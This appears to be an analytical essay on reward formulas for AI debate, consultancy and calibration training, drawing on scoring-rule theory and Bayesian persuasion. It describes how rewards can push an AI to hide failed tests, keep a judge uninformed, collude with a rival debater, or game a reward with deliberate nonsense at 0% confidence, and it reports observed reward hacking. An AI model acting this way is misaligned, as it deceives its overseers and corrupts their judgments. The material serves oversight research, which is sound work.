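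Rewarding the AI with the judge's plain probability thus does not protect against empty persuasion when the AI argues alone. Having an opponent seems to matter more. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate, because consultants defending wrong answers gained the most when arguments were selected for persuasiveness.

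### Verdicts and graded beliefs

If everything the AI writes on a question leaves the judge somewhere between 5% and 30%, a verdict reward gives every output 0, so training can't favor the best over the worst. A graded reward still scores them differently. However, a verdict reward adds nothing for moving a judge from 96% to 98%, so it avoids the log-odds reward's incentive to keep refining arguments that have already secured the verdict.

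Averaging repeated verdicts softens the step at 50%, but not always by much. Suppose that a model judge always names the likelier answer, and that its log-odds vary from one sample to the next around a typical value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. These are the average vote shares for several typical beliefs:

| Typical belief | Average vote share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 56% |
| 70% | 95% |
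| 72% | 97% |
| 96% | almost 100% |

Moving this judge from 50% to 52% raises the vote share by six points, while moving it from 70% to 72% raises it by less than two. Although a reward equal to the vote share is linear in that share, for this judge it favors small shifts in belief near 50% much more strongly than a reward equal to the belief does. If the judge's samples varied less, the reward would be closer to one based only on the verdict.

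A judge whose votes rarely change also gives a critic little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to convince their judge, with the help of the known answers, but it learned slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too noisy and too hard to sway.

### Every increasing reward is half of a proper rule

A persuasion reward such as ln p may seem trustworthy because it comes from a strictly proper scoring rule. But any smooth f whose slope is positive comes from some strictly proper rule. To build the rule, let the score be f(p) when the answer is correct, and choose a score for wrong answers whose slope is

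−p · f′(p)/(1 − p).

Integrating this slope gives the score itself, up to a constant. A judge who believes q and reports p then has an expected score that changes with p at the rate

q · f′(p) − (1 − q) · p · f′(p)/(1 − p) = (q − p) · f′(p)/(1 − p).

This is the usual derivative for a proper rule, with weight w(p) = f′(p)/(1 − p). The weight is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the rule is strictly proper.

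The linear score, which gives p for a right answer and 1 − p for a wrong one, makes a judge exaggerate. If the score for a wrong answer is p + ln(1 − p) instead, the rule is strictly proper. A judge who believes 70% then expects 0.34 from reporting 70%, 0.21 from reporting 90% and 0.29 from reporting 50%. Log-odds for a right answer also give a strictly proper rule when the score for a wrong answer is −p/(1 − p), the negative of the odds. Even p¹⁰⁰ can be the score for a right answer in a strictly proper rule, although as a persuasion reward it is only 0.006 when the judge is at 95%.

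Reid and Williamson (2009) write in *Composite Binary Losses* that "properness alone completely specifies one partial loss from the other". They credit the underlying theorem to Shuford and colleagues in the 1960s. A persuasion reward uses only the partial loss for correct answers. The other partial loss, which would have punished false confidence, never takes effect, so knowing that the reward is proper tells us almost nothing about its shape.

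Symmetry is a real constraint. Suppose the rule must treat the two outcomes alike, so that reporting p for a wrong answer scores the same as reporting 1 − p for a correct one. The two halves then fit together only if

f′(p)/f′(1 − p) = (1 − p)/p.

A reward taken from a symmetric proper rule must be about 32 times as steep at 3% as at 97%, so a small shift earns the AI more in a losing case than in a winning one. This is why the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rewards all fall by a factor of 32 to 34 between the first and last shifts in the table of two-point shifts. The plain probability and log-odds don't satisfy the condition. Symmetry still leaves the designer plenty of room. Reid and Williamson show that the designer can choose one half of the rule freely on half of the scale and work out the rest from it.

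### Log-odds, logarithms and probabilities in preference training

The choice between these rewards also arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare two responses and say which they prefer. Developers usually fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives each response a number r and assumes that people prefer the first of two responses with probability

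1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The difference r₁ − r₂ is then the log-odds that people prefer the first response, so training on r amounts to using a log-odds reward. The response people prefer may still be incorrect.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that this equivalence holds under the Bradley–Terry formula. They object that small increases in a preference probability already close to 100% bring as much reward as larger increases around 50%. They propose using the preference probability itself as the reward, which also avoids infinite rewards when every comparison favours the same response.

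In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) set the reward for each response to the logarithm of the probability that it beats a reference response, ln(1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))). They call this a log-sigmoid transformation, after the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The argument starts from the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength γ, the best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(reward/γ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If γ is 1 and the reward is a log-probability, this factor is the probability itself. The trained model then writes what the starting model would have written, given that the response was better than the reference by the reward model's estimate.

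Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two responses, one with a 99% chance of beating the reference and the other with a 99.9% chance. If the reward is the log-odds of winning, the trained model becomes about ten times as likely to write the second as the first, compared with only 1.01 times if the reward is the logarithm of the chance. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If it can't, the tenfold preference would mostly amplify noise.

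The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, the reference was a response better than about 85% of the starting model's attempts. For harmlessness, it was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Models trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw one at every distance from the starting model. They produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two tricks that the reward models scored too highly. The choice of reference was essential, since applying the same formula without one gave worse results than the raw reward.

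Logarithms also make it easier to combine judgments. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good enough on helpfulness and the same on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Each response's log-odds add up to 4.39, so the two responses tie. The logarithms of the chances add up to the logarithm of their product, which is the chance of being good enough on both counts if the two judgments are independent. That chance is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second.

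Later work favoured the plain probability. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, on several versions of the same reward. Another model then compared its responses with those of the starting model, with a correction for length, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement:

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
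|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Raw reward, clipped around its running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Raw reward, rescaled to its running range | 67.0% |
| Probability of beating a reference | 70.8% |

The raw reward led to severe reward hacking. The plain probability did best, but simple rescaling came close without changing the curve's shape, so the size of the rewards may explain much of the plain probability's advantage. The plain probability and the log-sigmoid also used different reference responses, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of shape. Their slopes per unit of log-odds are p(1 − p) and 1 − p respectively, which are almost equal when p is close to 1, so with the same reference they would give almost the same incentive to improve an already good response.

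Where the curve is steep matters too. Fu and colleagues tried a bounded reward that stayed nearly flat at first and then rose abruptly. The model improved slowly early on and later hacked the reward anyway. They recommend a reward that is steepest where the model starts and then levels off.

The plain probability did little to raise the models' peak performance during training. It mainly prevented a later collapse, and one of the four models tested, Qwen3-4B, showed no clear collapse even with the raw reward. The benefit was also smaller with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's lack of a separate network for predicting rewards, since large rewards can destabilise such a network.

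The way GRPO normalizes rewards may be a further reason. The algorithm takes several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the responses lead the judge to similar probabilities, each reward differs from the average reward by about f′(p) times the difference between that response's probability and the average. The standard deviation contains the same factor, so dividing by it cancels f′(p). With this division, the choice of f matters only when responses to the same prompt lead to widely different probabilities.

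### Four rewards for training debaters

Arnesen and colleagues compared rewards for debaters directly. Their model wrote two speeches for the same side of a question, and the judge's final beliefs after them were C₀ and C₁. Training then pushed the model to prefer the first speech with probability

1/(1 + e^(−γ(f(C₀) − f(C₁)))),

where γ sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. Their main experiments used the plain probability with γ = 7, so a speech that left the judge ten points higher had a target preference of 67%, whether the beliefs were 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%. With the logarithm and γ = 1, the same two pairs would have targets of 67% and 53%.

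They tried the plain probability, the logarithm, the log-odds and a binary version, which always preferred the speech with the higher belief, however small the difference. The binary version isn't the same as a verdict reward, because it still prefers a speech that leaves the judge at 31% to one that leaves her at 30%. For the three graded rewards, they chose γ so that the preferred speeches had the same total weight across the training data. This kept a reward from winning merely because its numbers were larger. Each version had one round of training, and these were the win rates:

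| Training reward | Against the starting model | Against the binary version | Against the plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 76% | 71% | 42% |
| Logarithm | 79% | 67% | 41% |

All three graded rewards clearly beat the binary version, so the size of a shift in belief was useful information. The gaps among the graded rewards were smaller and, with only one round of training for each, could partly reflect luck.

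The test may also have favored the plain-probability reward. Two models debated each question twice, swapping sides, and a model won if the judge's confidence in it averaged more than 50% over the two debates. A percentage point of confidence therefore counted the same on either side. Of the three graded rewards, only the plain probability also weights points equally during training. The logarithm gives more weight to points gained on the side that is harder to defend, and log-odds give more weight to points gained in any debate with a lopsided result.

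The comparison's main limitation is that it measured which debaters won, not whether the judge reached more correct answers. The consultancy results of Khan and colleagues show that an AI can win more often without making the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues used the plain probability for the rest of their training, so they have no figures for the logarithm or log-odds to compare with the four-point gain in judge accuracy.

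## When the reward favours leaving the judge uninformed

Arnesen and colleagues counted how often their debaters won, but an AI can sometimes earn more reward by telling the judge less. Some persuasion rewards encourage this even when the judge is too careful to be fooled.

### Evidence that could go either way

Suppose an AI has written a program, and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that it is correct. The AI can run a thorough test while she watches, but it doesn't know how the test will turn out. A pass would raise her belief to 99%, and a fail would lower it to 1%. The two results are equally likely, so her belief after the test will still average 50%. The same holds for any evidence if the judge updates correctly. If she could predict that the evidence would raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

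Running the test therefore can't change the judge's average belief. It only spreads her possible beliefs further apart, and the curvature of f determines whether the AI gains from that. These are its average rewards:

| Reward | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.69 | −2.31 |
| Quadratic | −0.25 | −0.49 |
| Spherical | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0 |

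A reward equal to the plain probability p is linear, so a pass raises it as much as a fail lowers it. The logarithmic and quadratic rewards are concave, meaning that they flatten out as p rises, so a fail lowers them more than a pass raises them. An AI trained on either does better to skip the test. A convex reward such as p² would favour taking the test, which raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.49. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove the general rule that someone whose payoff is concave in the listener's belief does best to disclose nothing, and someone whose payoff is convex does best to disclose everything.

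An accuracy reward built from the same logarithm favours running the test, because its average, the curve G, is convex. Removing the outcome from the formula reverses this incentive, so the reward favours skipping the test.

The incentive to avoid evidence also depends on the judge's starting belief. If a piece of evidence would move her from 10% to either 5% or 15%, showing it lowers the AI's logarithmic reward by 0.144 on average. If it would move her from 90% to either 85% or 95%, the reward falls by only 0.0015 on average. A quadratic reward falls by 0.0025 on average in both cases. A logarithmic reward therefore discourages open-ended checks mainly on answers that the judge doubts, where checking is often most useful.

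### Showing the judge part of the evidence

A verdict reward is neither concave nor convex, and the best policy can lie between silence and full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. She convicts nobody if there is no investigation, and 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovers the truth.

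The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts twice as many people as are guilty, although she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. An AI that earns 1 whenever the judge accepts its program could do the same with a set of tests that every correct program and three in seven faulty ones pass.

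For any other reward, the best policy can be found using the concave closure of f, which is the lowest concave curve that never dips below f. If f is plotted against the judge's belief, a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph traces this closure. The closure's height at the judge's starting belief is the highest average reward that any disclosure policy can bring.

The log-odds reward is concave below 50% and convex above it, so in the program example the AI does better by disclosing evidence selectively than by staying silent or showing the full test, both of which average 0. Suppose the evidence can't move the judge's belief below 1% or above 99%. The AI's best policy then raises her belief to 99% about 41% of the time and lowers it to about 16% the rest of the time, for an average reward of 0.90. It shows conclusive evidence for about four fifths of the correct programs, and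 treats the remaining correct programs and nearly all the faulty ones alike so that the judge can't tell them apart.

### When the AI already knows the evidence

These results assume that the AI settles on a disclosure policy before it sees the evidence, that the judge knows the policy, and that the AI reports its test results truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the last assumption can be relaxed. If the judge knows which test the AI ran and can verify any result it shows her, the outcome is the same even when the AI can hide results.

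Making the AI report every result doesn't solve the problem either. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but the prosecutor in the example reports everything the investigation finds and still gets 60% of defendants convicted. A developer who shows the judge the output of every tool the AI uses still lets the AI choose which tools to use.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a different situation, in which the sender already knows the evidence and can withhold it but can't fake it. Suppose that the evidence on different programs would justify beliefs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, equally often. If the AI withheld all of it, the judge would be at 50% on every program, so the AI would gain by showing the evidence that justifies 70% or 90%. Once it does, the judge can infer from silence that the evidence justifies 10%, 30%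 or 50%, and her belief after silence falls to 30%. The AI then gains by showing the 50% evidence too, which lowers her belief after silence to 20% and makes it worth showing the 30% evidence. Only the worst evidence stays hidden, and the judge can infer what it is. Economists call this unravelling. It happens under every increasing f, because at each step the AI only has to prefer a higher belief to a lower one.

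Neither model quite fits an AI that trains against a frozen judge. The AI has often seen the evidence before it writes, as in Grossman and Milgrom's model, but the judge doesn't learn to read silence as bad news. Suppose the AI tests its program in private, shows passes and hides fails, and silence leaves the judge at 50%. The AI's average reward is −0.35 under the logarithm, −0.13 under the quadratic rule and 0.745 under the plain probability. Each is higher than the AI would get by always staying silent or always showing the result. The judge's average belief that a program is correct is now 74.5%, although only half of the programs are correct.

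The curvature of f therefore matters most when the AI can't predict how the judge will react, for example when it is deciding whether to run a test in front of her. When it can predict her reaction, any increasing f rewards the AI for hiding bad results from a judge who doesn't treat silence as a bad sign.

Retraining the judge on the AI's recent outputs can restore some of the unravelling, since she learns that a missing test result often means a fail. But she also has to know whether the AI had a result to hide. If the AI could not run a test in half the cases, her belief after seeing no result should be about 34%. An AI with a failed test still gains by hiding it, because showing it would put her belief at 1%.

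The human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had good reason to be suspicious of consultants, but in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than both debaters in a debate combined, so the judge had to notice that one passage was missing while reading many others. Participants concluded that a dishonest consultant who was asked for opposing evidence could say that the story contained none. They advised judges to ask for particular passages by line number, including random ones from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't quoted.

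### Two debaters who both gain from confusion

An opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage, but the rewards can also give two debaters a shared interest in hiding things. Under the logarithmic reward that Michael and colleagues used, the two debaters' rewards add up, in natural logarithms, to

ln p + ln(1 − p) = ln(p(1 − p)),

which is highest when the judge is at 50%. The totals for the two debaters under each reward are:

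| Reward | Judge at 50% | Judge at 70% | Judge at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −1.39 | −1.56 | −4.62 |
| Quadratic | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.98 |
| Spherical | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| Probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any strictly concave reward gives the highest total when the judge's belief is at 50%, for the same reason that it discourages an AI from running a test. A debater who doesn't know which side the evidence will favour is in the same position as the programmer who doesn't know whether the program will pass.

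If the debaters do know which side the evidence favours, the favoured one still gains by showing it. Under the logarithmic reward, moving the judge from 50% to 99% raises that debater's reward by 0.68 and lowers its opponent's by 3.91. Each debater would therefore reveal the evidence when it was the favoured one, but over many debates both would earn more if neither ever did. Kovařík and Carey (2019) warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that debaters whose rewards aren't zero-sum may adopt a policy of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

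In self-play, where one model writes both sides, the debaters can leave the judge uninformed without any agreement. Suppose the model picks up a habit of dense, technical argument that leaves judges at 50% when a clear debate would have left them at 99% for one side. Under the logarithmic and quadratic rewards, the habit lowers the model's reward a little on the winning side and raises it a lot on the losing side. Averaged over both sides, the gain per debater is 1.62 under the logarithmic reward and 0.24 under the quadratic one, but zero under the plain probability or log-odds. A model that can tell which side is winning gains more by being obscure only when it is losing. Training is more likely to produce the general habit if the model can't tell, or if habits from one side carry over to the other.

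Michael and colleagues recognise that if both debaters use their best strategies, their arguments might be too complex for the judge to follow. They hope that she would then report her uncertainty and at least avoid being confidently wrong. Under their logarithmic reward, however, a judge stuck at 50% also gives the debaters their highest combined reward. This doesn't seem to have caused much trouble in their experiment, where they classified 4% of the mistakes in human debates (about one debate) as partly due to a confusing debate. But their debaters were people competing for places on a leaderboard over a few months, and reinforcement learning searches far more persistently for habits that raise reward.

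### Subtracting the opponent's score

A developer can remove the shared interest in confusion by paying each debater its own score minus its opponent's. The reward becomes f(p) − f(1 − p), and the two debaters' rewards always add up to zero. For the logarithm this gives

ln p − ln(1 − p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is the log-odds. For the quadratic score it gives

−(1 − p)² + p² = 2p − 1,

which is the plain probability, doubled and shifted. The log-odds and probability rewards are therefore the zero-sum versions of the logarithmic and quadratic ones. A developer who starts from the logarithm and wants the debaters' interests to be fully opposed ends up with log-odds, including its steepness at both ends of the scale.

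Even after the opponent's score is subtracted, a debater can still expect to gain or lose from new evidence. Suppose the judge is at 80% for answer A, and a test nobody has run is equally likely to move her to 70% or 90%. If the reward is the log-odds, the debater for A expects to gain 0.14 from the test and its opponent expects to lose 0.14. If the reward is the plain probability, both expect to gain nothing, so neither has a reason to make the effort to run it.

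### How much an opponent brings out

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) work out what rival senders will disclose. None of the senders knows the evidence in advance, and each chooses which tests to run. A sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. The senders therefore stop only when the judge holds a belief at which no sender would gain by adding more evidence. In terms of the stretched string, each sender's reward curve must touch its own string at every belief the judge might end up with.

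In debate, this condition distinguishes between rewards that otherwise look similar. The logarithmic and quadratic rewards are concave, so their curves touch the string everywhere. If both debaters say nothing, neither has a reason to start, and both prefer this outcome to any other. Full disclosure is also stable, but only because neither debater can undo what the other has revealed.

When the reward is the plain probability, its graph is a straight line, which also touches its string everywhere. Any amount of disclosure is therefore stable, and the debaters don't care how much there is.

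By contrast, when the reward is log-odds and the judge's belief in A has to stay between 1% and 99%, the debaters keep adding evidence until they have revealed everything. The curve for the debater defending A touches its string only when the judge's belief in A is below about 16% or exactly 99%. The opponent's curve touches its string only when that belief is above about 84% or exactly 1%. The only beliefs at which both curves touch their strings are 1% and 99%, so the debaters don't stop at any belief in between.

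Rewarding the debaters only on the judge's verdict has the same effect. If the judge is 60% confident in A, the debater against A is losing, so another test can't make things worse for that debater. One such test has an 80% chance of bringing her confidence just below 50% and otherwise makes her certain of A. If it falls below 50%, the debater for A is losing and has the same reason to run another test, and the exchange continues until nothing is left to reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that full revelation is the only stable outcome whenever the game is zero-sum and the payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear.

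This gives log-odds and verdict rewards an advantage over the plain probability. The advantage disappears when the debaters have already seen the evidence. In a debate about a short story that both debaters have read, for example, each passage helps one side, and that side gains by quoting it under any increasing reward.

Competition may also do less in practice than in this model. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that it can either increase or decrease what senders reveal. It is sure not to decrease it only if each sender, whatever the others reveal, can bring about any more informative result alone, which debaters with word limits often can't do. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender reveals the quality of their own proposal, much as several AIs might each defend their own answer. Each discloses more as the number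 of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), a laboratory experiment with people, adding a second sender increased the total information revealed but still left some hidden.

### Debates that are too short

Kovařík and Carey study what happens when debaters know everything but have time to say only a little. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and each argument truthfully reveals one. Each debater states a numerical answer and may make N arguments. The judge then forms a belief. Each debater's reward is the distance between its opponent's answer and that belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief. The rewards add up to zero and are linear in these distances.

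If each debater can make N arguments and the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the judge learns the truth, because either debater can reveal all the facts without help. With one more fact, the debate can fail. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of four switches are on, and each debater has three arguments. Until the judge knows the position of all four switches, she has no reason to move from 50%. The debaters have enough arguments between them to reveal all four if they cooperate, but a debater who prefers 50% to the truth can use its three on something irrelevant, and the other debater can then reveal only three switches.

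A debater can also waste its opponent's time. It might reveal that the thermometer in an experiment was faulty, which makes the judge dismiss the result. The opponent must then use an argument to reveal that someone had replaced the thermometer before the experiment. If each objection takes several arguments to answer, a few objections can use up the whole debate. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this problem by swapping the speaking order. If the debaters' rewards change a lot, the result is probably far from the truth.

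Their judge weighs each fact correctly but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to show her. When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, each debater presents its strongest ones, and the judge adds up their log-odds. Suppose answer A has two strong pieces of evidence for it, each worth 2 units of log-odds, and ten weak ones against it, each worth 0.5. A judge who starts at 50% and sees everything ends at 4 − 5 = −1, or a 27% probability that A is correct. If each debater can make only two arguments, she ends at 4 − 1 = 3, or 95%. A's opponent hid nothing, but the limit kept it from presenting eight of its ten pieces of evidence.

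A judge who thinks about what the debaters left out can do better. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), the judge announces in advance which arguments will win. In the paper's example, two economists argue opposite sides of whether past minimum wage increases mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician judging the debate doesn't know which economist has the 32, and has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can easily find four, so the examples alone don't distinguish them.

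The politician can still find out which economist has more examples by favouring examples that meet an arbitrary condition, such as coming from a country whose name has seven letters. The economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify. Whether each side can meet the condition is therefore evidence of how much it has left unsaid, even though the condition has nothing to do with wages.

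Heckett and Conitzer turn this into a general method. The economist with 32 examples can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, and the one with 8 can choose four in 70 ways. For each economist, the politician randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible sets of four and announces which ones. On average, the economist with more examples then has about 162 marked sets, and the other has about 0.3. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and the politician decides in advance, by coin flips, which of any two marked sets wins. The economist with more examples can almost always find a marked set that beats every marked set the other has. If the economists know each other's examples, the politician picks the right one at least 99.99% of the time.

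If the two sides don't know each other's examples, the politician can rank all the sets at random and let the higher-ranked one win. The weaker side then has the highest-ranked set with probability 70/(70 + 35,960), so the error is about 0.2%. In some problems of this kind, no rule can make the error fall faster than the ratio of the weaker side's options to the stronger side's.

The method rewards having more arguments, so it would favour the ten weak pieces of evidence over the two strong ones even if the strong ones outweighed them. The rule for the minimum-wage example has to cover about 65 million possible sets for each economist. Checking how well a given rule performs is fairly quick, but deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. The judge must also be able to commit to the rule. A frozen judge model is committed in the sense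 that its weights don't change, but nobody has designed its responses to reveal what the debaters omitted.

### Measuring how far a protocol favours the truth

Debaters' average reward doesn't show whether a debate has informed the judge. Under the logarithmic reward, two debaters who keep her at 50% earn −0.69 each, while two who bring her to 99% confidence in the correct answer average −2.31. A developer who watched only the average would think the first debate had gone better.

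Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure called the agent score difference. It compares what an AI earns for defending the true answer with what it earns for defending a false one:

ln p(true) − ln p(false).

Here p(true) is the judge's belief in the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is her belief in the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. If p(true) is 80% and p(false) is 60%, the difference between their logs is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29.

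When both sides of a debate speak simultaneously, the two conversations are the same, because a separate copy of the AI defends each answer. The probabilities then add up to 1, and the measure equals the judge's log-odds for the true answer. It is 0 for the debate that leaves her at 50% and 4.60 for the one that brings her to 99%.

Earlier experiments compared protocols by the judge's accuracy, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider misleading. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be highly accurate. That accuracy would reflect the honesty the AI already had. But a lie would earn the AI exactly as much as the truth, so the agent score difference, which shows whether the reward gives the AI a reason to stay honest, would be 0.

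The logarithms make the measure sensitive to small probabilities. If the judge ends at 2% after hearing the truth and 1% after hearing a lie, the difference is 0.69, more than twice the figure for 80% and 60%. To avoid infinite values, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues calculated all their reported results with a quadratic version. Written out, their formula simplifies to

2 × (p(true) − p(false)),

so the same subtraction that makes a quadratic reward linear for debaters also makes this measure linear. It gives 0.02 for the first pair of beliefs and 0.40 for the second, which reverses their order. A protocol's ranking can therefore depend on which version a developer uses.

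Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the debaters. Debate favoured the truth most. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without help, and when that happens the AI would earn the most reward by repeating what the judge already believed. A single argument with no conversation did no better than the unaided judge. The researchers suspect that talking with the consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

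They also found that debates with more persuasive debaters favoured the truth more. In simultaneous debates, however, they calculated both persuasiveness and the agent score difference from the same probability, so a link between the two is partly built in. The models were prompted to defend true and false answers, and none of them trained on the rewards. The experiment therefore measured how much more reward a model would get for defending the true answer, but didn't test whether a model would learn to tell the truth.

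## Unbounded penalties, floors and what training does with them

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues switched to a quadratic measure because the logarithmic score has no lower bound. The missing bound is harmless to a judge who only wants a high score. If she honestly reports her belief about a yes-or-no question, her expected score is never below −0.69, and she risks an infinite penalty only by claiming certainty she doesn't have. The missing bound causes problems when the score is only one part of a larger reward, or when a training algorithm has to learn from a handful of samples.

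In most of the relevant experiments, the AI reports its own probability, with no separate judge, so applying the results to a judge's beliefs is an inference. This inference is fairly safe for arguments that depend only on the reward formula. It is weaker where the AI's control over the scored probability matters, because an AI can report any probability itself but can change a judge's only by persuading her.

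### Adding a bonus for correct answers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), in which the model answers a question and states its confidence in the answer. It gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus the quadratic score of its confidence. If it states 80% confidence, its total reward is 0.96 when it is right and −0.64 when it is wrong.

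The bonus is meant to close the loophole that lets an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence earn a perfect score. Whether it succeeds depends on the rule. These are the expected total rewards for a model that states its confidence honestly:

| Chance that the answer is correct | Bonus plus quadratic score | Bonus plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
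| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

If an answer has chance c of being correct, its expected total reward under the quadratic rule is c², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected total is c minus the entropy of c, which is negative for every chance between 0 and about 65%. A model whose best answer falls in that range earns more by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence in it.

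The logarithmic total is lowest at 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. Above that point, small improvements raise the reward even while it is negative, so gradual training can move a model past 65%. Below it, small improvements lower the reward, so training pushes the model towards answers that are certainly wrong.

To find out which rules avoid this, let the bonus be λ. An honest model expects λc + G(c), where G is the convex curve that defines the scoring rule. Better answers never earn less if the slope, λ + G′(c), is never negative. Since G′(c) is the slope of a tangent that runs from S(c,0) to S(c,1), it equals S(c,1) − S(c,0). The condition is therefore

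S(c,0) − S(c,1) ≤ λ for every c.

Because G is convex, its slope is lowest at c = 0, so we only need to check the condition there. Under the quadratic score, a model that states 0% confidence scores 0 if its answer is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The gap is 1, so a bonus of 1 is just large enough. The spherical score has the same gap. Under the logarithmic score the gap is infinite, so no bonus satisfies the condition.

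A larger bonus does shrink the problem. With λ = 5, a deliberately wrong answer beats an honest attempt only when the attempt has less than about a 1.8% chance of being correct. A developer who wants to keep the logarithmic score could accept that.

The condition restricts only the penalty for stating low confidence in a correct answer, so it also allows unlimited penalties for confident mistakes. The earlier strictly proper rule, for example, scores p for a correct answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as p approaches 1. An honest model's expected score is c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c), which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so better answers score higher even without a separate bonus. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty for underconfidence is unlimited.

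### What models learned from the two rewards

The RLCR researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets:

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
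|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers plus quadratic score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correct answers plus logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness almost always gave a confidence above 90%, and on the other tests its calibration was worse than before training. Adding the quadratic score cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34. The error fell less for Qwen3-8B, a newer model, from 0.36 to 0.23.

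The logarithmic version did slightly worse on HotpotQA, but the researchers saw no sign of deliberately wrong answers. It failed, however, in a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained with the quadratic score was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The one trained with the logarithmic score answered nearly every question with "−1", which wasn't one of the options, and gave 0% confidence.

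The toy task made this failure likely. Even good predictions were right only about a third of the time, far below the 65% at which an honest attempt starts to earn more reward than a nonsense answer given with 0% confidence. The instructions also allowed the model to answer −1 with 0% confidence if it was really unsure, so it didn't have to discover the trick. On HotpotQA, the model got no such hint, and its average accuracy began at 40%, above the low point of the reward curve. The researchers think that this kind of reward hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. A more capable model might find the trick without a hint.

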